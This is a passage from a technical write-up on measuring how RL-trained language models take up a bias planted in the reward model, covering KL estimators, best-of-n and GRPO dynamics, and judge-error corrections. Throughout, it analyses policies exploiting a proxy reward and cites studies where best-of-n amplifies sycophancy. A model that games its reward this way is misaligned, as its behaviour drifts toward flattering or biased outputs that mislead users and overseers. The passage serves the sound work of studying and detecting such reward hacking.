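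The penalty weight $\beta$ can't replace a measured KL, because a PPO run and a GRPO run with the same $\beta$ are under different constraints. PPO normally subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the gradients for four arrangements. Only the plain log-ratio in the reward gives an unbiased gradient of the whole-answer KL. The same log-ratio in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it doesn't act as a penalty. GRPO usually puts the corrected estimate in the loss. Training was stable with this arrangement, but it doesn't optimize the objective in the formula.

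### The best-of-n formula

Best-of-n has no trained policy to sample log-probabilities from, but a formula gives its KL. Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL is the average logarithm of that density:

$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

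The last step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n can at most choose the better answer every time, which gives a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy.

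| n | KL from the formula | True KL with two equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |

The formula is accurate when each answer is so unlikely that the n samples almost never contain repeats. Answers of several paragraphs easily meet this condition, but one-word answers often don't. Beirami and colleagues also give a tighter estimate that uses the reference policy's probability of the selected answer.

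Tied scores cause a similar error even for long answers. If a judge gives its top mark to 20% of the reference policy's answers and best-of-n breaks ties at random, the KL can't exceed $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, however large n becomes. When the judge gives whole-number marks, experimenters can calculate the KL directly. If $F_k$ is the share of reference answers with mark $k$ or lower, best-of-n selects an answer with mark $k$ with probability $F_k^n - F_{k-1}^n$. The KL is the divergence of these probabilities from the original shares, $F_k - F_{k-1}$.

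One batch of samples is enough for the whole best-of-n curve. Gao and colleagues used an estimator that averages over all the subsets of n answers in a larger pool. Applied to the bias rate, it sorts the $N$ answers in the pool from lowest to highest score, sets $b_i$ to 1 if answer $i$ shows the bias and 0 otherwise, and computes

$$\text{bias rate at } n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, b_i$$

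The fraction is the probability that answer $i$ is the best in a random subset of size $n$. All points on the curve use the same samples, so their errors are correlated, but the curve is much smoother than it would be with fresh samples at each $n$.

The formula is still standard for large studies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used it up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They also reweighted the same answers by the exponential of their proxy reward, which imitates ideal training with a KL penalty. Both methods showed the same relationship between the amount of preference data and the best achievable gold reward. They did not train a policy, so their study does not resolve the gap that Gao and colleagues found between best-of-n and PPO.

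### Rescaled rewards

Multiplying every reward by a constant $c$ has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight by $c$, as *Reward Bias Substitution* notes. The algebra is short:

$$\mathbb{E}[c\,r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The factor in front doesn't affect which policy is best. That policy has a known form, in which each answer's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by an exponential of its reward, and the result is rescaled to sum to 1:

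$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the rewards within each prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, this optimal policy has a KL of $s^2/2\beta^2$ from the reference policy. With $s = 2$ and $\beta = 2$, that is 0.5 nats. Doubling every reward raises $s$ to 4 and the KL to 2 nats. The brand bonus also doubles, so its planted strength is still 0.5. The two runs would therefore have the same bias, planted strength and $\beta$ but end at different KLs. Reporting $\beta/s$ alongside $\beta$ would distinguish them.

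In GRPO the constant cancels when the algorithm standardizes rewards within each group, but this also makes the penalty's effective strength depend on how much those rewards vary. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier result that the effective penalty weight is $\beta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. If the policy's answers become more alike and $\sigma$ falls from 2 to 0.5, the penalty is only a quarter as strong relative to the original reward. The dose can therefore rise late in training even if the settings don't change.

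### A reference policy that moves

Some training programs replace the reference policy mid-run, often with a recent copy of the policy. The KL penalty then pulls the policy towards its recent state instead of its starting point. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such periodic resets as a way to keep a long GRPO run stable.

Resets compound the effect of the reward. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, show this for image generators, but the argument applies to any policy. If each round of training reaches the optimum for its current reference, it multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ once more. After $K$ rounds the policy is

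$$\pi^{(K)}(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{(0)}(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Four rounds therefore have the same result as a single round with a quarter of the penalty.

A log that records KL only to the latest reference hides most of this movement. With the normally distributed rewards above, it would show 0.5 nats after every round. The true distance from the original policy after four rounds is $4^2 \times 0.5 = 8$ nats, but the four logged values add up to only 2 nats. In this idealized case, $d$ adds up across rounds and KL does not. Gao and colleagues made the same assumption when they analysed training in several rounds. Real rounds usually stop short of the optimum, so the compounding is weaker in practice.

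Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment that rewarded legible text in images. When the reference model followed the policy quickly, the reward rose faster, but the KL from the pretrained model became large and unstable, and the images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds. As part of their remedy, they added a second penalty for moving away from the fixed pretrained model.

A reference that changes gradually causes the same confusion. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving average of the policy as its reference and finds that the KL to this average can level off while training continues. The "KL" in a log can also measure something else. In the GRPO baseline of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the current batch of answers. Experimenters should save the original policy and compute KL to it themselves.

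### Does KL still grow this way under GRPO?

Work from 2025 and 2026 does not confirm the quadratic pattern for GRPO. Several studies show KL curves, but none of those considered here fits an exponent to KL against steps, and many of the curves are nearly flat. In *GRPO-λ* (2025), KL stayed quite stable throughout training, which the paper attributes to a limit on how much bad answers could shift the policy. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) reports that KL fluctuated and then stabilized under a penalty. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found occasional spikes in KL but no unbounded growth.

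*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) shows both behaviours in one project that used GRPO to make a model less inclined to flatter its users. In the first version, KL rose and answers became degenerately short before the run collapsed. After the researchers set a minimum answer length, KL stayed close to zero while the reward improved.

These results don't contradict the 2022 finding either. Gao and colleagues saw KL grow quadratically only without a penalty, and it levelled off when the penalty was strong. Several of the GRPO runs had a penalty or some other brake. A fair test would train with GRPO and no penalty, measure KL to the original policy, and fit the exponent. Until then, experimenters should measure KL at every checkpoint rather than infer it from the step count.

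KL is useless as an axis when its curve is flat, because checkpoints from step 200 and step 2,000 land in the same place even though the policy may still be changing between them. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) reports that the KL for answers barely moved when held within a fixed budget, while the model's implied distribution over prompts kept drifting from its starting point. A planted bias could likewise grow at constant KL if it displaced an earlier change to the policy.

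In such runs, steps are the better axis. Ghosh and colleagues found that in GRPO training on mathematics problems, reward rose slowly at first, then faster, and then levelled off as steps increased. Their formula explained at least 91% of the variation in each run, across three models and two group sizes. They did not fit reward against KL divergence. Their rewards came from checkable answers, so the bias rate may follow a different curve.

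### What to log and plot

At each checkpoint, experimenters should record the step, the bias rate, the average answer length, and the KL to the original policy, summed over whole answers. They should also record the average reward with and without the bonus, and the reward's standard deviation within prompts. The write-up should give the learning rate, the batch size, the penalty weight, where the penalty enters the calculation, and the step of every reference reset. Saving these numbers during training takes little effort, and some are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

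For a single training algorithm, the main plot should show uptake against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and a second plot against steps should show when uptake begins. If the curves differ in shape, the write-up should include both, since a claim that uptake levels off or accelerates may hold on only one of them. Each run should have its own line, because runs reach a given KL at different steps and averaging them at equal steps can make a sharp rise look gradual.

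Best-of-n results belong in a separate plot, with n on a logarithmic scale and the KL from the formula marked as an upper bound. To compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, experimenters can plot the bias from each method against the reward without the bonus. This shows how much bias each adds for the same improvement in the rest of the score.

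## Working out the expected curve before training

Experimenters can use a simple model of the bias to draw an expected uptake curve before training. This curve is derived from assumptions about the reward and the training algorithm rather than from data, so a measured curve with a different shape suggests that at least one assumption was wrong.

The model has one yes-or-no bias, such as naming the coffee-machine brand. An answer $y$ earns a quality score $q(y)$, plus a bonus of $b$ points if it shows the bias:

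$$r(y) = q(y) + b\,v(y), \qquad v(y) = 1 \text{ if the answer shows the bias, otherwise } 0$$

The reference policy shows the bias at the same rate $p_0$ on every prompt. Quality has the same distribution in biased and unbiased answers.

### Where a penalized run ends up

As noted earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. For one prompt, the policy maximizes

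$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

while its probabilities sum to 1. Treat each $\pi(y)$ as a free number, add a Lagrange multiplier for the sum, and set the derivative to zero. The result is

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

and exponentiating both sides gives the formula.

To get the bias rate $p$, add up the new probabilities of all the biased answers and divide by the total for the unbiased ones. Quality contributes the same average factor to both totals, so it cancels:

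$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{b/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds of the bias by $e^{b/\beta}$. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the same relation for a correct and an incorrect reasoning step, with the difference in reward in place of $b$.

For a bias that starts at 10%, the formula gives:

| $b/\beta$ | Bias rate | Uptake, in percentage points | KL spent on the bias, in nats |
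|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 13 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 35 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 86% | 76 | 1.58 |
| 6 | 98% | 88 | 2.15 |
| No limit | 100% | 90 | 2.30 |

The curve is S-shaped and steepest at a bias rate of 50%, which it reaches when $b/\beta$ equals $\log((1-p_0)/p_0)$. This value is 2.2 for a bias that starts at 10%, 4.6 for one that starts at 1% and 6.9 for one that starts at 0.1%. A rare bias can therefore look harmless under a strong penalty. At $b/\beta = 2$, a bias that starts at 0.1% reaches only 0.7%, while one that starts at 10% reaches 45%.

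### Uptake against KL divergence

Because quality and the bias are independent, the policy's KL divergence splits into a part for each. The bias's part is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bias}} = p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

At full uptake, the bias itself contributes $\log(1/p_0)$ to the KL divergence from the starting model, or 2.30 nats for a 10% starting rate. This is the most it can contribute, however large the bonus.

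When $b/\beta$ is small, uptake is about $p_0(1-p_0)\,b/\beta$ and the cost is about $\tfrac{1}{2}p_0(1-p_0)(b/\beta)^2$. Eliminating $b/\beta$ gives

$$\text{uptake} \approx \sqrt{2\,p_0(1-p_0)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bias}}}$$

Early uptake therefore grows with the square root of KL. From a 10% start, a KL of 0.01 nats gives an increase of about 4.2 percentage points, and 0.04 nats gives about 8.5. The curve is initially a straight line when plotted against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, but seems to level off from the start when plotted against KL.

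A square-root limit also holds without the assumption of ideal training. Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the gain in reward can't grow faster than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ if high rewards are rare enough under the reference policy (if the reward has sub-Gaussian tails). A yes-or-no feature always meets this condition, and its uptake can rise by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For example, if a policy has moved only 0.02 nats from the reference policy, its uptake of any bias can have risen by at most 10 percentage points, whatever the training algorithm.

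Most of the KL in a real run would go to quality. For normally distributed quality scores, it is the $s^2/2\beta^2$ given earlier, where $s$ is their standard deviation within a prompt. In the brand example, the planted strength $b/s$ is 0.5 if the 2-point spread is taken as the spread within a prompt. Values of 1, 2 and 4 for $b/\beta$ then cost 2, 8 and 32 nats for quality, far more than the bias costs. Since total KL is nearly all quality, the curve simplifies to

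$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{b}{s}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

The log-odds of the bias rise linearly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the slope is proportional to the planted strength. A bias that starts at 10% reaches 45% at about 8.4 nats of KL when the strength is 0.5, and at about 2.4 nats when it is 1.

### Uptake against training steps

The exponential formula describes where training ends, not how it gets there. For the path, suppose that a single number $z$, the log-odds of the bias, controls the bias rate. Without a KL penalty, the part of the expected reward that depends on $z$ is $bp$. Plain gradient ascent moves $z$ at a rate of $b\,p(1-p)$, and a change in $z$ moves $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Multiplying the two gives

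$$\frac{dp}{dt} = b\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation of this form for the share of wrong answers when a checker marks each answer right or wrong.

Growth is very slow when the bias is rare. At a bias rate of 1%, $p^2(1-p)^2$ is about 0.0001, while at 50% it is 0.0625, more than 600 times as large. If the bias starts at 1%, the rise to 10% takes up 88% of the time needed to reach 50%. The curve rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle, and near the end as slowly as it began.

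The natural gradient gives a less extreme curve. It measures the size of an update by how much the policy's distribution changes, instead of by how much the parameters change. As *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) explains, this cancels the factor that comes from turning log-odds into probabilities. One factor of $p(1-p)$ drops out:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = b\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{bt}$$

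This is the logistic curve. It is also the earlier formula with $t$ in place of $1/\beta$, so in this ideal case training for time $t$ without a penalty gives the same bias rate as training to convergence with a penalty of $1/t$.

Adding a KL penalty to the plain gradient produces a plateau:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\big[\,b - \beta(z - z_0)\,\big]$$

Here $z_0$ is the starting log-odds. Growth stops when $z$ has risen by $b/\beta$, at the bias rate in the table above. A measured plateau could therefore come from the penalty, but a flat curve at a much lower rate may only mean that the run is still in its slow start.

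A real run also has sampling noise. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes natural-gradient training on a choice between two actions as logistic-type growth plus random drift. Rad and colleagues estimate that the drift shrinks with the square root of the group size. Because of this drift, two runs with identical settings can leave the flat stretch at different steps.

### What GRPO's normalization does

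Suppose first that answers differ only in whether they show the bias. In a large group, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is $b\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *SPPO* (2026) works out the resulting advantages for yes-or-no rewards:

$$A_{\text{biased}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{unbiased}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The bonus $b$ has cancelled. A bonus of 0.01 points pushes the policy exactly as hard as a bonus of 10 points. The growth equation becomes

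$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \big[p(1-p)\big]^{3/2}$$

which Rad and colleagues solved exactly. In their solution, the quantity $(2p-1)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ changes at a constant rate.

The following table gives the time until half the answers show the bias when $b = 1$, which is the model's counterpart of the onset step t50. The useful comparison is down each column, because experimenters would choose a different learning rate for each algorithm.

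| Starting bias rate | Plain gradient | GRPO in large groups, bias only | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 108 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 | 6.9 |

If the biased behavior starts out ten times rarer, its uptake takes roughly ten times as long under the plain gradient and about three times as long under GRPO. Under the natural gradient, uptake takes only about 2.3 units of time longer, whatever the starting rate.

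Differences in quality bring the bonus back into the equation. If quality has a standard deviation of $s$ within a group, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{s^2 + b^2p(1-p)}$ and

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{b\,p^2(1-p)^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + b^2 p(1-p)}}$$

When the bias is weak, quality accounts for most of the denominator, and growth follows the plain-gradient law with planted strength $b/s$ in place of $b$. At a strength of 0.5, the bias's contribution to the denominator slows growth by at most 3%. As the bias gets stronger, growth approaches the law in which $b$ cancels. When half the answers show the bias, doubling the strength from 0.5 to 1 speeds up growth by 84%, but doubling it from 4 to 8 adds only 8%.

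Under the same formula, the size of the bonus matters more when the bias is rare. At a bias rate of 1%, doubling the strength from 4 to 8 still speeds up growth by 68%. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their rigid answer format, where the size of the bonus hardly affected the rise from 20% to 30%. The model matches their result closely only if the ordinary judge's scores vary little within a group. At a bias rate of 25%, bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 give speeds that differ by 23% if the standard deviation of those scores is 0.1, and by 88% if it is 0.25.

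*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward difference. The bonus then matters only when it changes which answer gets the higher reward. With normally distributed quality and a planted strength of 0.5, a biased answer outscores an unbiased one 64% of the time.

GRPO can also lose the plateau that a KL penalty would otherwise produce. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that, for yes-or-no rewards, repeated GRPO updates with a penalty can have several resting points, and that a success rate of 100% is almost always one of them. A worked case for the bias shows why. In large groups where only the bias affects reward, growth stops where

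$$\beta\,(z - z_0)\,\sqrt{p(1-p)} = 1$$

If the bias starts at 10%, a penalty weight of 1 stops it at about 45%. Below a weight of about 0.7, the equation has no solution and the bias climbs to 100%. The GRPO runs in *Reward Bias Substitution* used a weight of 0.02, far below that threshold.

### How often a rare bias turns up

GRPO can only reward a bias that appears in the sampled answers. A group of $G$ answers contains at least one biased answer with probability

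$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

| Bias rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

The bias also has no effect in a group where every answer shows it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group "silent" if all its rewards are equal. For a yes-or-no reward, the probability of this is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. They checked this formula against 64 recorded answers by Llama-3.1-8B to each of 215,608 mathematics problems. For groups of 8, the formula gives 44% silent, and drawing groups from the recorded answers gave 43%. Their reward was correctness, but the calculation is the same for any yes-or-no feature.

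Bay and Yearick also derive the exact size of the update for a finite group. If $k$ of the $G$ answers earn the reward, the policy moves toward those answers and away from the others by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

One biased answer in a group of 8 gives a push of 0.33, two-thirds of the maximum of 0.5 that an even split gives. The push is this large because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies rare rewards. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that without the division, such an answer's advantage would be nearly three times smaller in groups of 8 and up to ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128.

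Averaged over all groups, a rare bias still gets much less push than the large-group equation predicts. At a 1% bias rate with groups of 8, the average update is about 26% of the large-group value. When $p$ is far below $1/G$, the average update is about $p\sqrt{G-1}$, so the bias grows as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx \sqrt{G-1}\;p^2$$

The flat start then lasts nearly as long as under the plain gradient. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 speeds up this stage by about 46% but also doubles the number of answers the policy must generate.

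When 1% of answers show the bias, few groups contain a biased answer, but a training step usually includes many groups. With 128 prompts per step and 8 answers to each, about ten groups per step would contain a biased answer. A bias that appears in 1 answer in 100,000 would take about 98 steps on average to appear once.

### Uptake under best-of-n

A judge that always prefers a biased answer selects one whenever the sample contains one. The bias rate is therefore the discovery formula with $n$ in place of $G$:

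$$p_n = 1 - (1-p_0)^n$$

From a 10% start, this gives 34% at $n = 4$, 57% at $n = 8$ and 81% at $n = 16$. Plotted against $n$ on a linear scale, the curve is steepest at the beginning rather than flat, because the bias can't reinforce itself as it does in training.

A limited bonus has a much weaker effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact expression for the change in any behaviour under best-of-n:

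$$p_n - p_0 = n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(v,\;u^{\,n-1}\big)$$

Here $u$ is the same score percentile as in the best-of-n KL formula, and the covariance is over the reference policy's answers. With normally distributed quality and a planted strength of 0.5, a bias that starts at 10% reaches only about 20% at $n = 16$ and 25% at $n = 64$. The modest rise in bold text that Zhang and colleagues saw under best-of-n looks more like this case than like an absolute preference.

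Errors in the bias detector can put a ceiling on uptake. Agrawal and colleagues studied best-of-n with a reward model that says only yes or no and sometimes approves wrong answers. They proved that the share of correct selections then levels off below 100%, however large $n$ becomes. For a planted bias, suppose that the detector's verdict is the entire reward and that best-of-n breaks ties at random. If the detector flags a share $h$ of biased answers and a share $f$ of the others, the ceiling is

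$$\frac{h\,p_0}{h\,p_0 + f(1-p_0)}$$

If 10% of answers are biased, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the others, about two thirds of the flagged answers are biased and the rest are false alarms. Selecting only flagged answers therefore caps uptake at a bias rate of 67%.

Whether training faces the same ceiling depends on the kind of error. If the detector errs at random each time it scores an answer, an unbiased answer earns the bonus only 5% of the time, and training can still drive the bias rate to 100%. Rad and colleagues similarly conclude that noise in a checker slows learning without changing where it ends, as long as the checker approves good answers more often than bad ones. But if the detector always flags certain unbiased answers, perhaps because they mention a similar brand, the policy can learn to give those answers too. The best policy under a weak KL penalty then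 has the same 67% ceiling as best-of-n.

### Uptake as the gap between proxy and gold reward

In this model, quality $q$ is the gold reward and $q + bv$ is the proxy reward. If the planted bias is the proxy's only error, the two rewards can drift apart only through the bonus:

$$\Delta\,\text{proxy} - \Delta\,\text{gold} = b\,(p - p_0) = b \times \text{uptake}$$

The proxy can overstate the improvement by at most $b(1-p_0)$, which is 0.9 points for the 1-point brand bonus with a 10% starting rate. Measuring uptake also measures the size of this overstatement.

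A feature without an upper limit has no such cap. Suppose instead that the reward model adds 0.01 points per word and that extra words don't change quality. If the lengths of the reference policy's answers are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 100 words, the best policy's answers are $100/\beta$ words longer on average than the reference policy's.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Gap from the 1-point brand bonus | Gap from rewarding length | Extra words |
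|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 points | 0.5 points | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 points | 2 points | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 points | 10 points | 1,000 |

A maximum answer length would eventually stop the growth in practice, but the gap could be very large by then.

The gap doesn't mean that answers get worse. In the ideal model, gold reward keeps rising as the penalty falls, because the policy also selects for quality. The bias merely takes a share of the improvement. At any moment, its share of the rise in proxy reward is

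$$\frac{b^2p(1-p)}{s^2 + b^2p(1-p)}$$

when quality is normally distributed. For the brand bonus this is 2% at a bias rate of 10%, 6% at 50%, and close to zero again once nearly every answer names the brand. The proxy-reward curve would give almost no sign of the bias, even while the bias rate passed 50%.

An independent yes-or-no bonus therefore can't explain the peak and decline in gold reward that define overoptimization. Gao and colleagues make the same point about a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If the gold reward is normally distributed and the noise is normal or small and bounded, optimization selects partly for noise, but gold reward still rises with proxy reward. They attribute most of the decline they saw to the policy moving to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, length might correlate with quality in the training data but stop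 helping beyond a certain point.

If gold reward falls below its starting level, as it did in Wang and colleagues' self-praise run, the bonus must have affected quality or something else must have gone wrong, because uptake alone would only open a gap between proxy reward and gold reward.

### Where real training departs from the model

Biased and unbiased answers may differ in quality. Shapira and colleagues' general result covers this case. In the notation used here, the odds of the bias are multiplied by

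$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{biased}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{unbiased}\big]}$$

with both averages taken over the reference policy's answers. Under light optimization, only the difference in average reward matters. Under heavy optimization, the few highest-scoring answers on each side dominate, so the direction can reverse. Suppose that biased answers score 1 point less on average, even with the bonus, but have a standard deviation of 2.5 points instead of 2. With normal scores, a 10% bias falls to 8% at $\beta = 2$, returns to 11% at $\beta = 1$ and reaches 57% at $\beta = 0.5$. An early decline wouldn't guarantee that the bias stays down.

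Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, using reward models with no planted bias. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average rewards. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n raised the rate of agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the rest. This supports the predicted direction of the effect but doesn't test the shape of the curve.

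Starting rates also differ between prompts. Suppose half the prompts start at 20% and the other half never produce the bias, so the average start is 10%. The overall bias rate is then 20%, 32% and 47% at $b/\beta$ of 1, 2 and 4, and it can never pass 50%. If every prompt started at 10%, the rates would be 23%, 45% and 86%. Experimenters who fit a single S-curve to the average would therefore infer a much weaker bonus than the one they planted. They can avoid this by fitting a separate curve to each group of prompts with similar starting rates.

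A language model's parameters affect many prompts and features at once, so learning the bias on one prompt can increase it on others and shorten the flat start of the curve. Training that targets one feature can also change others. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that penalizing length during GRPO training shortened answers as intended, but also made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. A bonus for one feature could likewise have side effects, including on quality.

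*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an unrewarded feature rises with a rewarded one. The researchers taught a small Gemma model two personas. "Alice" correctly answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The model initially used each name about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions, rewarding only correct answers. The share of answers that began with Alice's name rose to nearly 100%, and accuracy on B-labelled questions fell from 40% to zero. The name was never rewarded directly, but the model had learned it together with the rewarded behaviour.

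A feature's frequency can drift during training even if the feature has no link to reward. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that when plain gradient ascent is applied to a choice among fixed behaviours with equally high rewards, the one that starts out more common becomes more common relative to the others. Under the exponential formula, their proportions would stay the same. A brand mention in the policy's most common good answer could therefore spread without any bonus, which is another reason to train a control without the planted bias.

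Finally, a real network may never reach the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the KL penalty is weak, a network can put nearly all its probability on a few high-scoring answers much more easily than it can reproduce the whole ideal distribution. The bias rate on a prompt could then jump toward 0% or 100%, depending on whether those answers happen to show the bias. The argument is qualitative, so it doesn't give the penalty at which this collapse begins. If the collapse happens, the average over many prompts may still look like a smooth S-curve, and the jumps would be visible only in the bias rates for individual prompts.

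## Scoring the bias and separating it from other drift

To compare a measured uptake curve with the predicted one, experimenters need a score for the bias at every checkpoint. The score must be sensitive enough to detect the bias, and they also need a way to remove changes that training would have caused without the planted bias.

### Counting answers or comparing probabilities

Experimenters can score answers with a text search or a language-model classifier, the same methods they can use to award a bonus. A text search is better where it works, because it takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and makes mistakes that are easy to check. A scoring classifier should differ from the one that awards the bonus, because the policy may learn phrases that the bonus classifier wrongly rewards, and the same classifier would count those phrases as uptake.

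Counting biased answers works poorly when the bias is faint. If training raises the odds of naming the brand by 7%, a bias rate of 2% becomes 2.14%. Experimenters would need about 170,000 answers from each of two policies to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

A log-probability margin can reveal much smaller changes. Experimenters fix a prompt and the beginning of an answer, such as "I would buy a", and compare the probabilities that the policy gives to two continuations:

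$$\text{margin} = \log \pi(\text{brand} \mid \text{prompt and opening}) - \log \pi(\text{rival} \mid \text{prompt and opening})$$

If the ratio of the two probabilities rises by 7%, the margin rises by about 0.07. The policy computes these probabilities directly, so the margin has no sampling noise. But the policy may rarely open an answer that way, so a higher margin may change nothing that a user sees, and checking this still requires sampling answers.

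### Errors in the scoring judge

A classifier's mistakes distort the whole curve. Suppose it recognizes a share $q_1$ of biased answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes a share $q_0$ of the others (its specificity). As Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out for judges of accuracy, the observed rate is then

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p\,q_1 + (1-p)(1-q_0)$$

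With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a true rise from 2% to 30% looks like a rise from 6.7% to 30.5%. The apparent uptake is 23.8 percentage points instead of 28. Solving the equation for $p$ gives a standard correction:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates on answers that people have also labelled, and reporting a confidence interval.

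The correction can mislead if the scorer's error rates change during training. Suppose the true bias rate stays at 10%, but answers grow longer and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 10%. The observed rate then rises from 13.5% to 18%. Correcting it with error rates measured on early answers would show an uptake of about 5 points that never happened.

Fiedler gives a severe example of this problem. The denominator of the correction, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In the same case study, using one calibration for both models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Experimenters should therefore have people label samples from early and late checkpoints, and from both the biased run and its control. If the judge's accuracy differs between these groups,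 each group needs its own correction.

### Choosing prompts and a scale

If a bias applies only to prompts about kitchen equipment, and these make up 10% of all prompts, then a rise in the bias rate on those prompts from 20% to 90% raises the overall rate only from 2% to 9%. The overall rate reflects how often an average user sees the bias, but it understates how completely the policy has taken it up.

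In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran two classifiers on their training data. One checked whether a bias could have applied to an answer, and the other whether the answer showed it. For testing, they generated 100 prompts for each bias where the bias clearly applied but would be out of place. To test a preference for chocolate in recipes, for example, they asked for a Caesar salad dressing.

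Experimenters also need prompts where the bias has no natural place, such as a request for a letter of condolence. If the biased behavior becomes more common on these prompts, it has spread beyond its usual subject. Both sets of prompts should stay out of training and remain the same at every checkpoint.

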